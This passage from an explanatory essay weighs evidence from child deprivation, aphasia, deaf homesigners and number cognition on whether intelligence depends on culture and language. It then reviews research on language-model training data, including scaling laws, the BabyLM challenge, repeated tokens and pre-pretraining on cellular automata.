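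The English and Romanian study has the same weakness. In *Early life deprivation*, a comment on the study's adult results, Verhulst considers the contrast between children who left before and after six months its most important finding. The contrast suggests a threshold, which could be in either the length of deprivation or age. King's College London's *Deprivation in early childhood can affect mental health in adulthood* acknowledges that the study could not determine whether there is a window in which children are especially vulnerable. The Bucharest trial could not check the six-month threshold because its youngest foster child was nearly seven months old at placement.

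The Czech twins are evidence against a strict critical period for general learning, because they recovered almost average IQs after being deprived until they were seven. But they had ordinary care for their first year or so, and could have benefited from a sensitive period then. Different abilities may also have different periods. Among the adoptees who had spent more than six months in an orphanage, 26 of 101 showed a childhood pattern that researchers call quasi-autism, according to *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation*. Many of the same group's early cognitive delays faded.

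### What the children lacked

None of these children lost only company. The twins also lost food, sunlight, exercise, toys and conversation, and their stepmother beat them. In an orphanage, a child lies among other children but seldom gets an adult's attention. Most orphanages therefore remove only part of the social environment, since they leave a child with peers but without most of the people who could teach.

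Food is the easiest of these to separate, at least in part. *A loving family can boost children* (Sample, 2019) reports that the Bucharest researchers attributed the foster children's growth to more attentive care. They thought better food was an unlikely explanation because the institutions had fed the children adequately. Food in the adoptees' orphanages was much worse, but most of their cognitive delay faded, so poor food cannot easily explain why the Bucharest children did worse in the long run. It may still have caused some of the damage, and a child's body can catch up without the brain catching up fully.

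Humphreys and colleagues tried to find out which part of foster care raised IQ. When the children were 30 and 42 months old, observers watched videos of them with their preferred caregiver and rated how sensitive, stimulating and warm the adult was. These ratings could account for 49% of the effect on IQ at 18. Attachment security, meaning how readily the child used the caregiver as a safe base, could account for 71%. The percentages total more than 100 because good care and secure attachment overlap. Height, weight, head circumference, movement skills and the hormonal response to stress did not account for a significant part of the effect.

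This makes the relationship with the caregiver a likely cause, but the analysis is weaker evidence than the trial. The researchers assigned children to foster care at random, but they did not randomly assign some to warmer foster parents. A more alert child may bring out better care in an adult and also score higher later. The researchers also could not rule out food, schools and neighbourhoods as causes.

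The effects of touch, play and talk are even harder to separate. A foster mother who picks up a crying child usually speaks to it too, and the trial's social workers were trained both to encourage attachment and to help with language. By age 18, the largest gain from foster care was in verbal comprehension, at about 11 points. The gain in reasoning with shapes and patterns was about 6 points and not statistically significant. Conversation may therefore have been an important part of the benefit. Isolating the effect of language would require studying children who had loving families and enough food but no language they could take in. Some deaf children without sign language have been in this situation.

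### From children to machines

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that children need other people and asks why. When some feature of the environment is always present, a species tends to acquire genes that rely on it, because relying on it carries no penalty. The visual cortex relies on light in this way, although it probably inherits much of its structure for seeing. Yudkowsky thinks that if one in ten of our ancestors had grown up in total darkness, we would have evolved to do without light. The retina could have sent the brain simple made-up shapes to train the visual cortex. The retinas of many mammals do something similar before the eyes open, producing waves of activity that help wire up the visual system.

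Human infants have always had people around them, since an infant left alone soon dies. Natural selection has therefore never favored children whose minds could develop in isolation. The absence of such children is no evidence that they couldn't have evolved, or that genes couldn't hold the necessary information. Engineers also have options that evolution lacks. No series of small useful changes leads to wheels or steel bones, so animals never evolved them, but people build cars and skyscrapers. On this argument, the harm done by deprivation shows what a human brain needs in order to develop, but is little evidence of what intelligence requires in general.

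Research on deprivation fits the first half of this well. Nelson's team list language, responsive caregivers and patterned light among the things a brain needs to develop normally. But responsive care was never as reliable as daylight. Throughout human history, parents died, fell ill or had too many children, so coping with poor care must have been of some advantage. If children still suffer lasting harm from it, protection may have had drawbacks or been difficult to evolve. Possibly, most children who received very little care died, leaving few survivors for natural selection to act on.

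A better answer to Yudkowsky is that at least part of what other people give a child must be information that genes could not have supplied. Daylight has changed little over the history of our species, so genes could in principle have replaced whatever the visual cortex learns from it. But languages change within centuries, and a baby of any ancestry can learn whichever one it hears. No genome could have contained Czech vocabulary or the use of zero in advance.

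This answer is correct, but it supports only part of the culture view. Yudkowsky does not deny that a learner needs information, only that it must come from other people. Studies of children cannot show how long a learner would take to find that information alone, because no one expects even a well-cared-for child to reinvent arithmetic or writing during childhood.

The pattern of recovery suggests that both sides are partly right. The twins' missing words and ignorance of pictures were gaps in knowledge, which the twins filled quickly once people taught them. The adoptees' lasting problems with attention and with strangers look more like brain development that went wrong without an expected input, since the adoptees had many years in good homes to learn what other children knew. If so, the damage that is hardest to repair is the least relevant to machines, because it depends most on how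 human brains happen to grow. The division is not exact, since the low verbal scores in Bucharest at 18 show that gaps in knowledge can also last when later care is poor or unstable.

A machine need not share these vulnerabilities, though it may have others, such as the early bad habits that the AdA team suspected in its networks. Finding out whether an artificial learner has something like a sensitive period would require experiments on that learner, not studies of children from Romanian orphanages.

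Deprivation studies still show that the same kind of learner, with the same genes, may end up with very different abilities depending on how others treat it. The Bucharest trial is strong evidence of this because researchers chose at random which children to offer a family. The twins show the risk of judging a learner by its performance in a poor environment. At seven they would have failed almost any test of general capability, but four years later they were close to average. Two boys cannot show that every learner would catch up, let alone that a machine would. But their recovery is a reason not to assume that a system which seems limited after learning in a restricted environment will stay limited once it has more to learn from.

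## Whether thinking needs a language

Deprivation studies cannot isolate the effect of language, which is easier to see in adults who lose language after brain damage and in deaf people who grow up without a sign language among hearing relatives.

The claim that thinking needs language can mean that nobody can think without words, that some abilities never develop without them, or that a learner without language cannot inherit what other people have found out. Someone could deny that thoughts are made of words and still believe that a child without language would miss most of human knowledge.

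### Adults who lose their language

Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, such as a stroke. People with severe aphasia can neither put thoughts into words nor understand other people's sentences, so if thought requires language, they should be unable to think. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews many cases of people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, reason logically, work out causes, find their way around and understand what somebody else believes. Researchers carefully tested these patients' vocabulary and grammar to make sure they had lost language itself and not just control of their speech.

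Some people with aphasia also lose other abilities. Fedorenko and colleagues attribute this to damage that extends into neighbouring parts of the brain, which is a reasonable explanation. A patient who has lost both language and reasoning may have lost them separately, but a few people who reason well with almost no language are enough to refute the claim that all reasoning requires it.

Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. Researchers find a person's language network, a set of areas in the left hemisphere, by comparing brain activity while the person reads or listens to language with activity during a similar task without language. These areas respond to speech, writing and signing, and to both grammar and the meanings of words. When the same person does arithmetic or formal logic, takes a working memory test, reads computer code or thinks about other people's beliefs,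 the language network is almost inactive and other networks are active instead. Fedorenko and colleagues know of no kind of thinking that uses the language network, but they accept that someone may yet discover one.

Good language also does not guarantee good reasoning. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome, another genetic disorder, have varying degrees of intellectual disability but handle word meanings and sentence structure almost normally.

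In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, the linguist Jeffrey Watumull draws on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art to argue instead that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. Perhaps some thoughts do arise this way, but a person with aphasia can still follow a logical argument, which shows that many others don't depend on having words.

Adults who lose language can still reason, so they don't need it as a tool for reasoning. But all these patients had used language for years before their injuries. It may have helped build abilities that no longer depend on it, much as people can still multiply after forgetting the lessons that taught them how. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore limit their strongest claim to mature brains.

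### Deaf people who grow up without a language

Only about 5 to 10% of deaf children have deaf parents who sign, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017). The others have hearing parents who do not know a sign language when the child is born, and few of these parents become fluent. Where there are no schools or services for deaf children, some reach adulthood without learning any language. They communicate with gestures they invent themselves, known as homesign.

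Homesigners let researchers study the symbolic environment apart from the social one. The adults whom Gagne and Coppola studied in Nicaragua have families, friends and neighbours, and they mix easily with strangers, but they don't share a language with anyone.

Fedorenko and colleagues report that deaf people deprived of language in childhood can still learn mathematics, reason about how things are related, follow chains of causes and gain a rich knowledge of the world. Some kinds of reasoning develop late, and the lack of language does harm in many areas, unsurprisingly, since language is such an important source of information. They add that babies, crows, elephants and octopuses solve problems without language.

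Words can help a child reason even if reasoning is possible without them. In some experiments, children did better at comparing the sizes of objects after an adult called the bigger one "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Teaching a word or symbol for "same" has helped children and non-human primates with problems about relations. The labels may help simply by drawing attention to the feature that matters.

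A homesign system can have regular word forms and a consistent way of marking the subject of a sentence, so it is more than pointing and miming. But it lacks some features of a full language. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* describes a homesigner who showed falling snowflakes by wiggling his fingers while his hand stayed in one place, so he expressed how they moved but not where. Children who learn an established sign language string together signs for the manner and the path of a movement, which homesigners seldom do.

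One reason may be that nobody else needs the system. A homesigner's relatives use the gestures with him but never with each other, and they don't fully share his system. When homesigners in Nicaragua were brought together, a shared sign language emerged.

### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. A school that opened in Managua in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils had 125 by 1981 and 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. The first pupils arrived as homesigners, each with different gestures. They created a new language by communicating with one another, and later pupils learned it from them. Researchers call those first pupils the first cohort and the next group the second cohort.

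*Thematic roles* reports that even the first cohort uses word order to show who did what to what, at least when a person or animal acts on an object. Other features take longer to develop. The first signers of Central Taurus Sign Language, which is also about 50 years old, seem to have had no consistent way to distinguish the one who acts from the one acted upon, but the second and third generations did.

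A group of learners can therefore create a language that nobody has given them. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point about culture as a whole, that somebody had to find it without a teacher. It also gives some support to the open-ended play view, because the children's main resource was one another. But they also had human brains, which may have evolved to learn and perhaps to create languages, and they lived among hearing people in a society full of objects, jobs and institutions to talk about. Artificial agents left to invent a language would need some substitute for these.

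The first cohort's version of the new language also had few signs for mental states, such as "know" and "think". Researchers could therefore test whether people who have a language but few words for mental states have more trouble understanding what others think.

### Knowing that someone else is wrong

Psychologists often test this understanding with a false-belief task. In a typical version, Sally puts a marble somewhere and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must predict that Sally will act on a belief the child knows is false. Hearing children usually begin to pass at about four.

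In *Language and theory of mind*, Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007) tested 176 deaf children aged from nearly four to just over eight. Those with hearing parents were significantly delayed in theory of mind, whether they used spoken English or American Sign Language. Deaf children of deaf parents, who had signed from birth, did as well as hearing children, so deafness itself did not cause the delay.

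*The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* notes that children with late language have just as much difficulty with versions of the test that use hardly any words, which suggests that they don't fail simply because they misunderstand the question. Their scores depend on both their vocabulary and their grasp of sentences like "She thinks that the marble is in the basket". Such a sentence can be true even when the marble is somewhere else, so mastering it may help a child to represent a mistaken belief. Alternatively, deaf children may miss the everyday conversations in which hearing children learn that people disagree, forget and get things wrong.

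In most cases the ability develops late. Russell, Hosie and colleagues, in *The development of theory of mind in deaf children*, gave a false-belief test to deaf children aged 4 to 16 and found that significantly more of the 13- to 16-year-olds passed than of the younger children. Jones, Gutierrez and Ludlow (2015), in *Confronting the Language Barrier*, found that deaf children performed like younger hearing children. Martín, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) conducted a systematic review, *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals*, because earlier diagnosis and better hearing devices may mean that deaf children now perform differently.

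*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of young adults that fits the language explanation less well. Hearing participants did better than deaf ones on harder tests, such as understanding sarcasm or a double bluff, and the few deaf participants who had signed from birth did no better than the others. However, the test was probably in writing, which may have disadvantaged deaf participants, and the results included people who had failed the control questions.

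Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed Nicaraguan signers for two years and published the results in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009). They used a picture story, described in Scientific American (2009), in which two boys put a toy under a bed, one of them leaves, and the other moves it. The participant chooses a picture to complete the story, and the correct one shows the returning boy looking under the bed. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few mental-state signs and did not show false-belief understanding. Signers of the richer, later form did better. During the two years, some of the early signers improved their language, and their false-belief scores also rose.

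These signers had decades of social experience and still failed, so social experience alone was evidently not enough for them. But nobody randomly assigned them to learn more signs. Those who improved may have spent more time with other signers, who could have taught them about other minds as well as new words.

According to *False belief understanding in deaf children*, measurements of where infants look and for how long suggest that children between 6 and 24 months may expect people to act on mistaken beliefs, though psychologists dispute what this shows. Pyers's own interpretation, as she told Scientific American, is that an implicit understanding of false belief develops early, and that people need advanced language "to unlock the ability to productively use it".

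Gagne and Coppola tried to remove almost all language from the test. They worked with four homesigners, six signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. Each participant first chose the best of three plates of cookies. Everyone chose the plate with four cookies, then discovered that those four were ceramic. A newcomer who had not seen this came in, and the participant could earn a small sum by correctly predicting that the newcomer would choose the ceramic cookies. In another test, participants saw that a matchbox contained a key and had to predict whether a newcomer would use the box with a candle or cigarettes, or with something that locks.

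| Group | Predicted the fake cookies | Predicted that the newcomer would expect matches |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners consistently predicted that the newcomer would act on the truth, as if the newcomer already knew what they knew, so they were not guessing. Yet they understood that somebody sitting opposite sees the other side of a mug. They also passed a "false photograph" test, in which the experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, replaced it with a truck, and asked what the developing photograph would show. All four correctly chose the duck. They could therefore keep track of what an outdated picture showed, even though they apparently couldn't keep track of an outdated belief.

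These results are suggestive, but the groups are tiny. If homesigners were as likely as the Spanish speakers to pass the cookie test, all four would fail about one time in 16. The Spanish speakers' results also show that a full language does not guarantee success. Gagne and Coppola suspect that schooling and contact with a wide variety of people matter as well. They also point out that hearing people ran the tests, and that deaf people are used to being around hearing people who know things they don't. So a homesigner might reasonably assume that a hearing newcomer had found out about the cookies.

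Five of the six signers had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier and had not improved since. This is hard to reconcile with the gains Pyers and Senghas found over two years. Gagne and Coppola suggest that the number of words a language has for thoughts may matter, since late learners of Australian Sign Language, which has many, do seem to improve as adults.

Adults with aphasia can still understand false beliefs after losing their language. If the results from deaf people hold up, language helps people develop this ability, but they don't need language to use it once they have it.

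### Exact numbers

Words appear to play a different role in counting. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon asked whether the Pirahã of the Amazon could handle quantities above three without exact number words. They did very badly, and their errors grew in proportion to the quantity, as is typical when people estimate. They made mistakes even when they only had to match a row of objects one for one, which raised the possibility that they had no concept of an exact large number.

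Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests with more people. They suspected that some of the errors had occurred because Gordon used batteries on an uneven surface, where they could roll. They sat 14 adults at a flat table, set out four to ten spools of thread, and asked for the same number of balloons.

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct |
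|---|---|
| In a row, with the balloons to go alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a row of irregular clusters | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

In the first two tasks, participants could put a balloon beside each spool without knowing how many there were. They did much worse on the other tasks, which required them to keep track of the exact quantity across space or time. Frank and colleagues conclude that the Pirahã know when two sets must match exactly but have no means of keeping track of the quantity.

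They also checked whether the Pirahã lack number words. When they added spools one at a time, everyone called a single spool *hói*, which looked like a word for "one". When they started with ten spools and took them away, people used *hói* for as many as six spools. The word is therefore more like "few" than "one".

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene doubted these results, and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke raised possible biases in the experiment, according to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, gives number words a larger role, in recognising exact quantities above three. Both sides agree that people without number words do badly at remembering exact quantities. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) reports that English speakers make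 similar errors when they are kept from counting. This fits the view that number words are a tool, since people who know them still do worse when they cannot use them.

The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have words for numbers only up to about five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004) found that they could compare and add much larger quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Both peoples may have little use for exact numbers in daily life, so their difficulties could come from a lack of practice rather than a lack of words.

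Nicaraguan homesigners help separate these explanations, because they live in a society where exact numbers matter. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four homesigners aged 20 to 29. All four had jobs and could recognise coins and notes. Three performed above chance on every money task, including deciding whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note. For comparison, the researchers tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

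When the homesigners saw a card with up to three objects on it, they always held up the right number of fingers. With more than three, they were right only 44% of the time, although they could look for as long as they liked. Their wrong answers were usually close. In one story, a homesigner held up nine fingers for ten sheep. Both comparison groups counted and did much better. When the experimenter showed each card for only a second or two, too briefly for anyone to count, the homesigners got 31% of the larger sets right and the hearing Nicaraguans 34%. The homesigners could estimate about as well as the hearing Nicaraguans, but had no way to improve much on an estimate.

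The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact size. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers, then stirred the objects, removed one, or doubled them. If the number hadn't changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97% of the time. If it had changed, they never repeated it, and they nearly always adjusted their fingers in the right direction.

In a different task, the homesigners had to match a set of objects or a series of knocks on the fist. They matched 33% of sets larger than three, compared with 91% for the hearing group and 94% for the deaf signers. They sometimes raised one finger for each object they could see, which helped, but they had not turned this into a general method of counting. None of them used it for the knocks, where it would have been most useful because each knock is gone before the next one comes.

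People seem able to represent exact quantities up to three without number words, though the normal development of this ability may still depend partly on language. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to their first language late performed worse even with these quantities.

Thinking about larger exact numbers seems to require an invented system of symbols, though not necessarily words. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that tally marks, written numerals or an abacus might serve as well. Fedorenko and colleagues likewise distinguish the word "nine" from the numeral 9, and arithmetic does not activate the brain's language areas. This explains how someone who has lost words to severe aphasia can still calculate using another set of symbols.

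### What people can learn without shared words

The homesigners' trouble with numbers is also evidence about cultural inheritance. The people around them already knew how to count, so the homesigners didn't need to invent it. They evidently learned much of their culture by watching and taking part, including how to work and handle money. But a hearing child learns to count by repeatedly hearing the same words in the same order while somebody points. A deaf child who sees only the pointing misses the sequence of words, which is the essential part.

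A shared language can greatly reduce the copying loss in Henrich's model, because a teacher can explain what the learner would otherwise have to guess. Someone who cannot hear the number words may lose nearly all of a counting routine when copying it, however many skilled people are nearby.

This supports the culture view's claim about present skills more than its claim about the ability to learn. The homesigners reasoned, estimated and understood exactness without a language, so they did not need one to be intelligent. But living among people who could count did not teach them to count. A learner can benefit from a store of knowledge only if it is in a form the learner can take in.

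## Whether anything can replace human text in training

A language model takes in inherited human knowledge as text, and its developers decide how much text it gets and what kind. This lets them run experiments that nobody may run on children. They can train one model on about as much language as a child hears and another on much of the internet, or replace part of the text with patterns that no person wrote, and compare the results.

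### How prediction improves with more text

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A simple formula described how well the models predicted:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln p over the tokens a model has to predict, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited text. The researchers chose the constants A, B, α and β to fit their results.

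Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart, fitted the formula again to 240 of them, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

At 100 million tokens, D^0.3658 is about 844, so the data term is 2085.43/844, or about 2.47. At 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, it is about 0.075. For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion weights, the total loss would be about 4.37 with the smaller amount of text and 1.97 with the larger. These losses mean the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 1 in 79 after the smaller amount and 1 in 7 after the larger. Each further improvement requires more text,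 since halving the data term takes about 6.7 times as much.

Both figures are extrapolations, because the original models were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The uncorrected constants would give 2.16 and 0.14. The practical advice drawn from the formula is to increase model size and text in equal proportion. This advice has held up better than the constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms it.

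These papers are now mostly of historical interest. The formula describes models trained on each text only once and without reinforcement learning. It also measures prediction, not general capability. A lower loss may come from better reasoning, but it may also come from having learned more names or from better guesses about which of two synonyms a writer chose. The formula does show that a model trained only to predict text does so much worse when it has little text to learn from.

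### A child's share of language

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests what a model can learn from an amount of language closer to what a child encounters. Entrants may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* that current models are often pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. That is on the order of 100,000 times the 100-million-word limit.

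*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's current rules. The standard collection has about 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation. Entrants may substitute other texts. The organisers limit training to about ten passes through the text because they think hundreds of repetitions would be unlike anything a child experiences, and because long training runs favour teams with more computers.

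One of the tests, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, they scored lower than both Llama and people.

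The gap between grammar and other knowledge remained in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model trained under that year's 100-million-word rules.

| Test | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 78.2% | 50% |
| Knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 55.4% | 50% |
| Remembering which objects are in which box | 22.3% | 20% |

This model evidently learned a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it learned almost nothing about how the world works, at least as these tests measure it. A child has also seen cups fall and dogs run away, and has opened boxes. A child who learns more than the model from the same number of words may therefore be a better learner, or may have learned from things other than words.

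Earlier rounds let entrants add some of what the models lacked. One category supplied pictures along with text, and another let the model practise with a larger language model as its teacher. In the winning entry of the 2025 teacher category, the small model completed stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. No entry with a teacher beat the best text-only models, and no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines. This is weak evidence against the value of social interaction and images, because few teams tried adding them and a score from another program is a poor substitute for interaction with a parent.

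Training on too little text seems to limit a model's ability to learn as well as its knowledge. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's amounts of text could not do this reliably. They cite earlier research on "induction heads", parts of a network that help it learn from a prompt by finding an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copying what followed it. These appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. However, DeepMind's AdA learned to pick up new tasks in a few attempts without reading anything, so the necessary experience may not have to be text. If billions of tokens of human text were necessary, the culture view would have strong support.

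### Reading the same text again

A developer who is short of text can train the model on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) extended the formula for loss to this case and found that repetition helps less each time. Training for up to about four epochs, or passes through the text, was nearly as good as training on new text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that, under this formula, U tokens can never be worth more than (1 + R*) · U new tokens, however often they are repeated, where R* is a constant that reflects how quickly repeats lose their value.

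Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value directly. Suppose a model reads 100 million tokens four times and then predicts as well as a model that read 340 million different tokens once. The 300 million repeated tokens did the work of 240 million new ones, so each was worth 0.8 of a new token. In general the value is

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U),

where U is the amount of unique text, D is the total that the model reads including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of unique text that would have given the same loss in a single reading.

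In their experiments, with models of up to 361 million weights, a token read a second time was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after four or five readings at ordinary training budgets, and after about ten when the model read 300 tokens for each of its weights. Too much repetition can also do harm, since about a quarter of the runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single reading of the same text would have given. For 500 million unique tokens, they estimate that a model with 164 million weights and about five readings does best, and that more computation than this makes the predictions worse.

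Those limits depend on the training method. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that larger datasets can be repeated more times, which the 2023 law did not account for. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues combined repetition with larger models, stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and the pooled predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that, with 200 million tokens, their baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match this approach.

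Even if such methods made 100 million tokens as useful as a billion, the model would still have the equivalent of less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's training data. Repetition can replace some of the text for a model that already has a lot, but it cannot make up the difference between the amount of language a child encounters and the amount used to train a modern model, or supply a fact that is missing from the text.

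### Content and structure

Models trained on the same amount of text can learn different things depending on the kind of text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text with models trained on the same amount of *Britannica*. The BabyLM models scored 7 to 8 points higher on grammar, while the *Britannica* models scored 17 to 22 points higher at keeping track of which objects are in which box. An encyclopedia presumably contains little about boxes, but the way it is written may help a model learn to keep track of things over longer passages.

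Selection and rewriting help too. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) had a language model summarise BabyLM's English text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with a larger network and a vocabulary of single characters, this raised their score 11 points above the baseline and put them first in the multilingual category when they submitted. However, synthetic text of this kind still derives from human text, and because the model that wrote the summaries had learned from far more than 100 million words, it probably passed some of its knowledge of what matters in a text to the small model.

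To test whether human content is necessary, researchers need data that have structure but no human content. One method is pre-pretraining, which trains a model on artificial, non-linguistic data before pretraining it on text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) proposes that text is useful for pretraining mainly because of its structure rather than its meaning. A text follows hidden rules, such as a plot, a recipe or a proof, and a model has to infer them to predict the text well. If this is what makes text valuable, other data with hidden rules should help too.

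### Training on cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change together, step by step, according to a rule about their neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, a cell is alive or dead, and its next state depends on how many of the eight cells around it are alive. Lee and colleagues made their data like this:

1. They fill a 12-by-12 grid at random, with each cell in one of ten states. Opposite edges of the grid join up.
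2. They give a very small neural network random weights and use it as the rule. It looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and selects the cell's next state. Nobody trains this network.
3. They apply the rule to every cell at once, over and over, and record the series of grids.
4. They compress the record with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If it shrinks to half its size or less, the pattern is too simple and they discard it.
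5. They cut each remaining grid into 36 squares of two cells by two. A square can have 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 different contents, and each becomes a token.

The model then learns to predict the next token in a series of grids, as it would with text. Each series follows a new random rule, so memorising earlier rules helps little. To predict well, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the later ones. After 164 million tokens of this, Lee and colleagues keep most of the network, replace the parts specific to the automaton's vocabulary, and train it on text in the usual way.

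The benefit was measured in perplexity, which is e^L, so a lower number means better prediction. On a collection of web pages, a model with three billion weights had 5.8% lower perplexity when it trained first on cellular automata than when it skipped that stage. Across web text, mathematics and code, models that had this first stage reached the same quality up to 1.6 times faster. Cellular automata also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

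Gains on reasoning tests were uneven. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 37.9% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 36.6%. On a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it solved 36.5% within four attempts, up from 25.9%. Lee and colleagues also found that the network trained on grids had 22 times as many attention heads with the pattern-matching behaviour of induction heads as a network with random weights. Training on meaningless grids can thus produce part of the mechanism that BabyLM models seem to lack.

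A 5.8% reduction in perplexity is a reduction of about 0.06 in loss. By the corrected formula, a model trained on 9 billion tokens would need roughly 45% more text to improve as much. That would be a large gain from 164 million tokens of computer-generated patterns. But the model still needed the 9 billion tokens of text, because it could not have learned facts about the world, such as what a recipe is, from a cellular automaton.

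### A stronger baseline

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from the artificial data or from a weak comparison. They first repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, with a 400-million-weight model, 164 million automaton tokens and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity fell by 5.4%, close to the original result.

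Stern and colleagues then changed the starting values of the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens and that training gradually adjusts. The original setup drew these values at random from a bell curve with a spread of 1. Reducing the spread to 0.02 improved the model *without* pre-pretraining by 9%, a larger gain than the cellular automata had given. There was then no clear difference between the models with and without pre-pretraining. Stern and colleagues did not search again for the best amount of automaton data under the new setting, so this experiment alone does not prove that the data are useless.

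Their next experiment did include such a search. They trained a 336-million-weight model on different amounts of text and added artificial data to the text, using additional computation. They tried cellular automata and strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to remember which brackets are still open. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, both kinds of data improved prediction, even against the best baseline. By 1 billion tokens, the advantage had disappeared if the model started from the best settings. It persisted with the poorer settings, which may explain why earlier studies kept finding it.

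So a model learns something from abstract patterns that helps with language, and it helps most when the model is trained on about as much language as a child encounters. With more text, the model apparently learns the same things from the text.

Extra training uses computation that could have gone into training on more text. Stern and colleagues therefore also fixed the total computation and moved a share of it from text to the first stage. Besides automata and brackets, some of these tests included computer code and an artificial language in which the model must look up values it has seen assigned to names.

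| Situation | Size of the test | Share for the first stage | Effect on predicting new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text is scarce | 100 million tokens, read repeatedly, with 10^18 arithmetic operations in total | 1%, 5% or 10% | Worse with every artificial dataset |
| Text is plentiful | 1, 3 or 9 × 10^18 operations | 1% or 5% | No significant improvement |
| Training is long | 881 million weights, 50 billion tokens | 1% | No improvement |

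On this measure, ordinary text always did at least as well as artificial data. This was true even when text was scarce, which is when artificial data should be most useful. Another pass over the same 100 million tokens was still a better use of computing time than training on any of the artificial data.

Results on other tests were slightly more mixed. With scarce text, the artificial look-up language raised the grammar score from 72.1% to 73.1%. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, that language and computer code raised the score on a collection of 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to between 0.097 and 0.108. But a first stage of ordinary web text raised it to 0.106, so the improvement may have nothing to do with artificial data.

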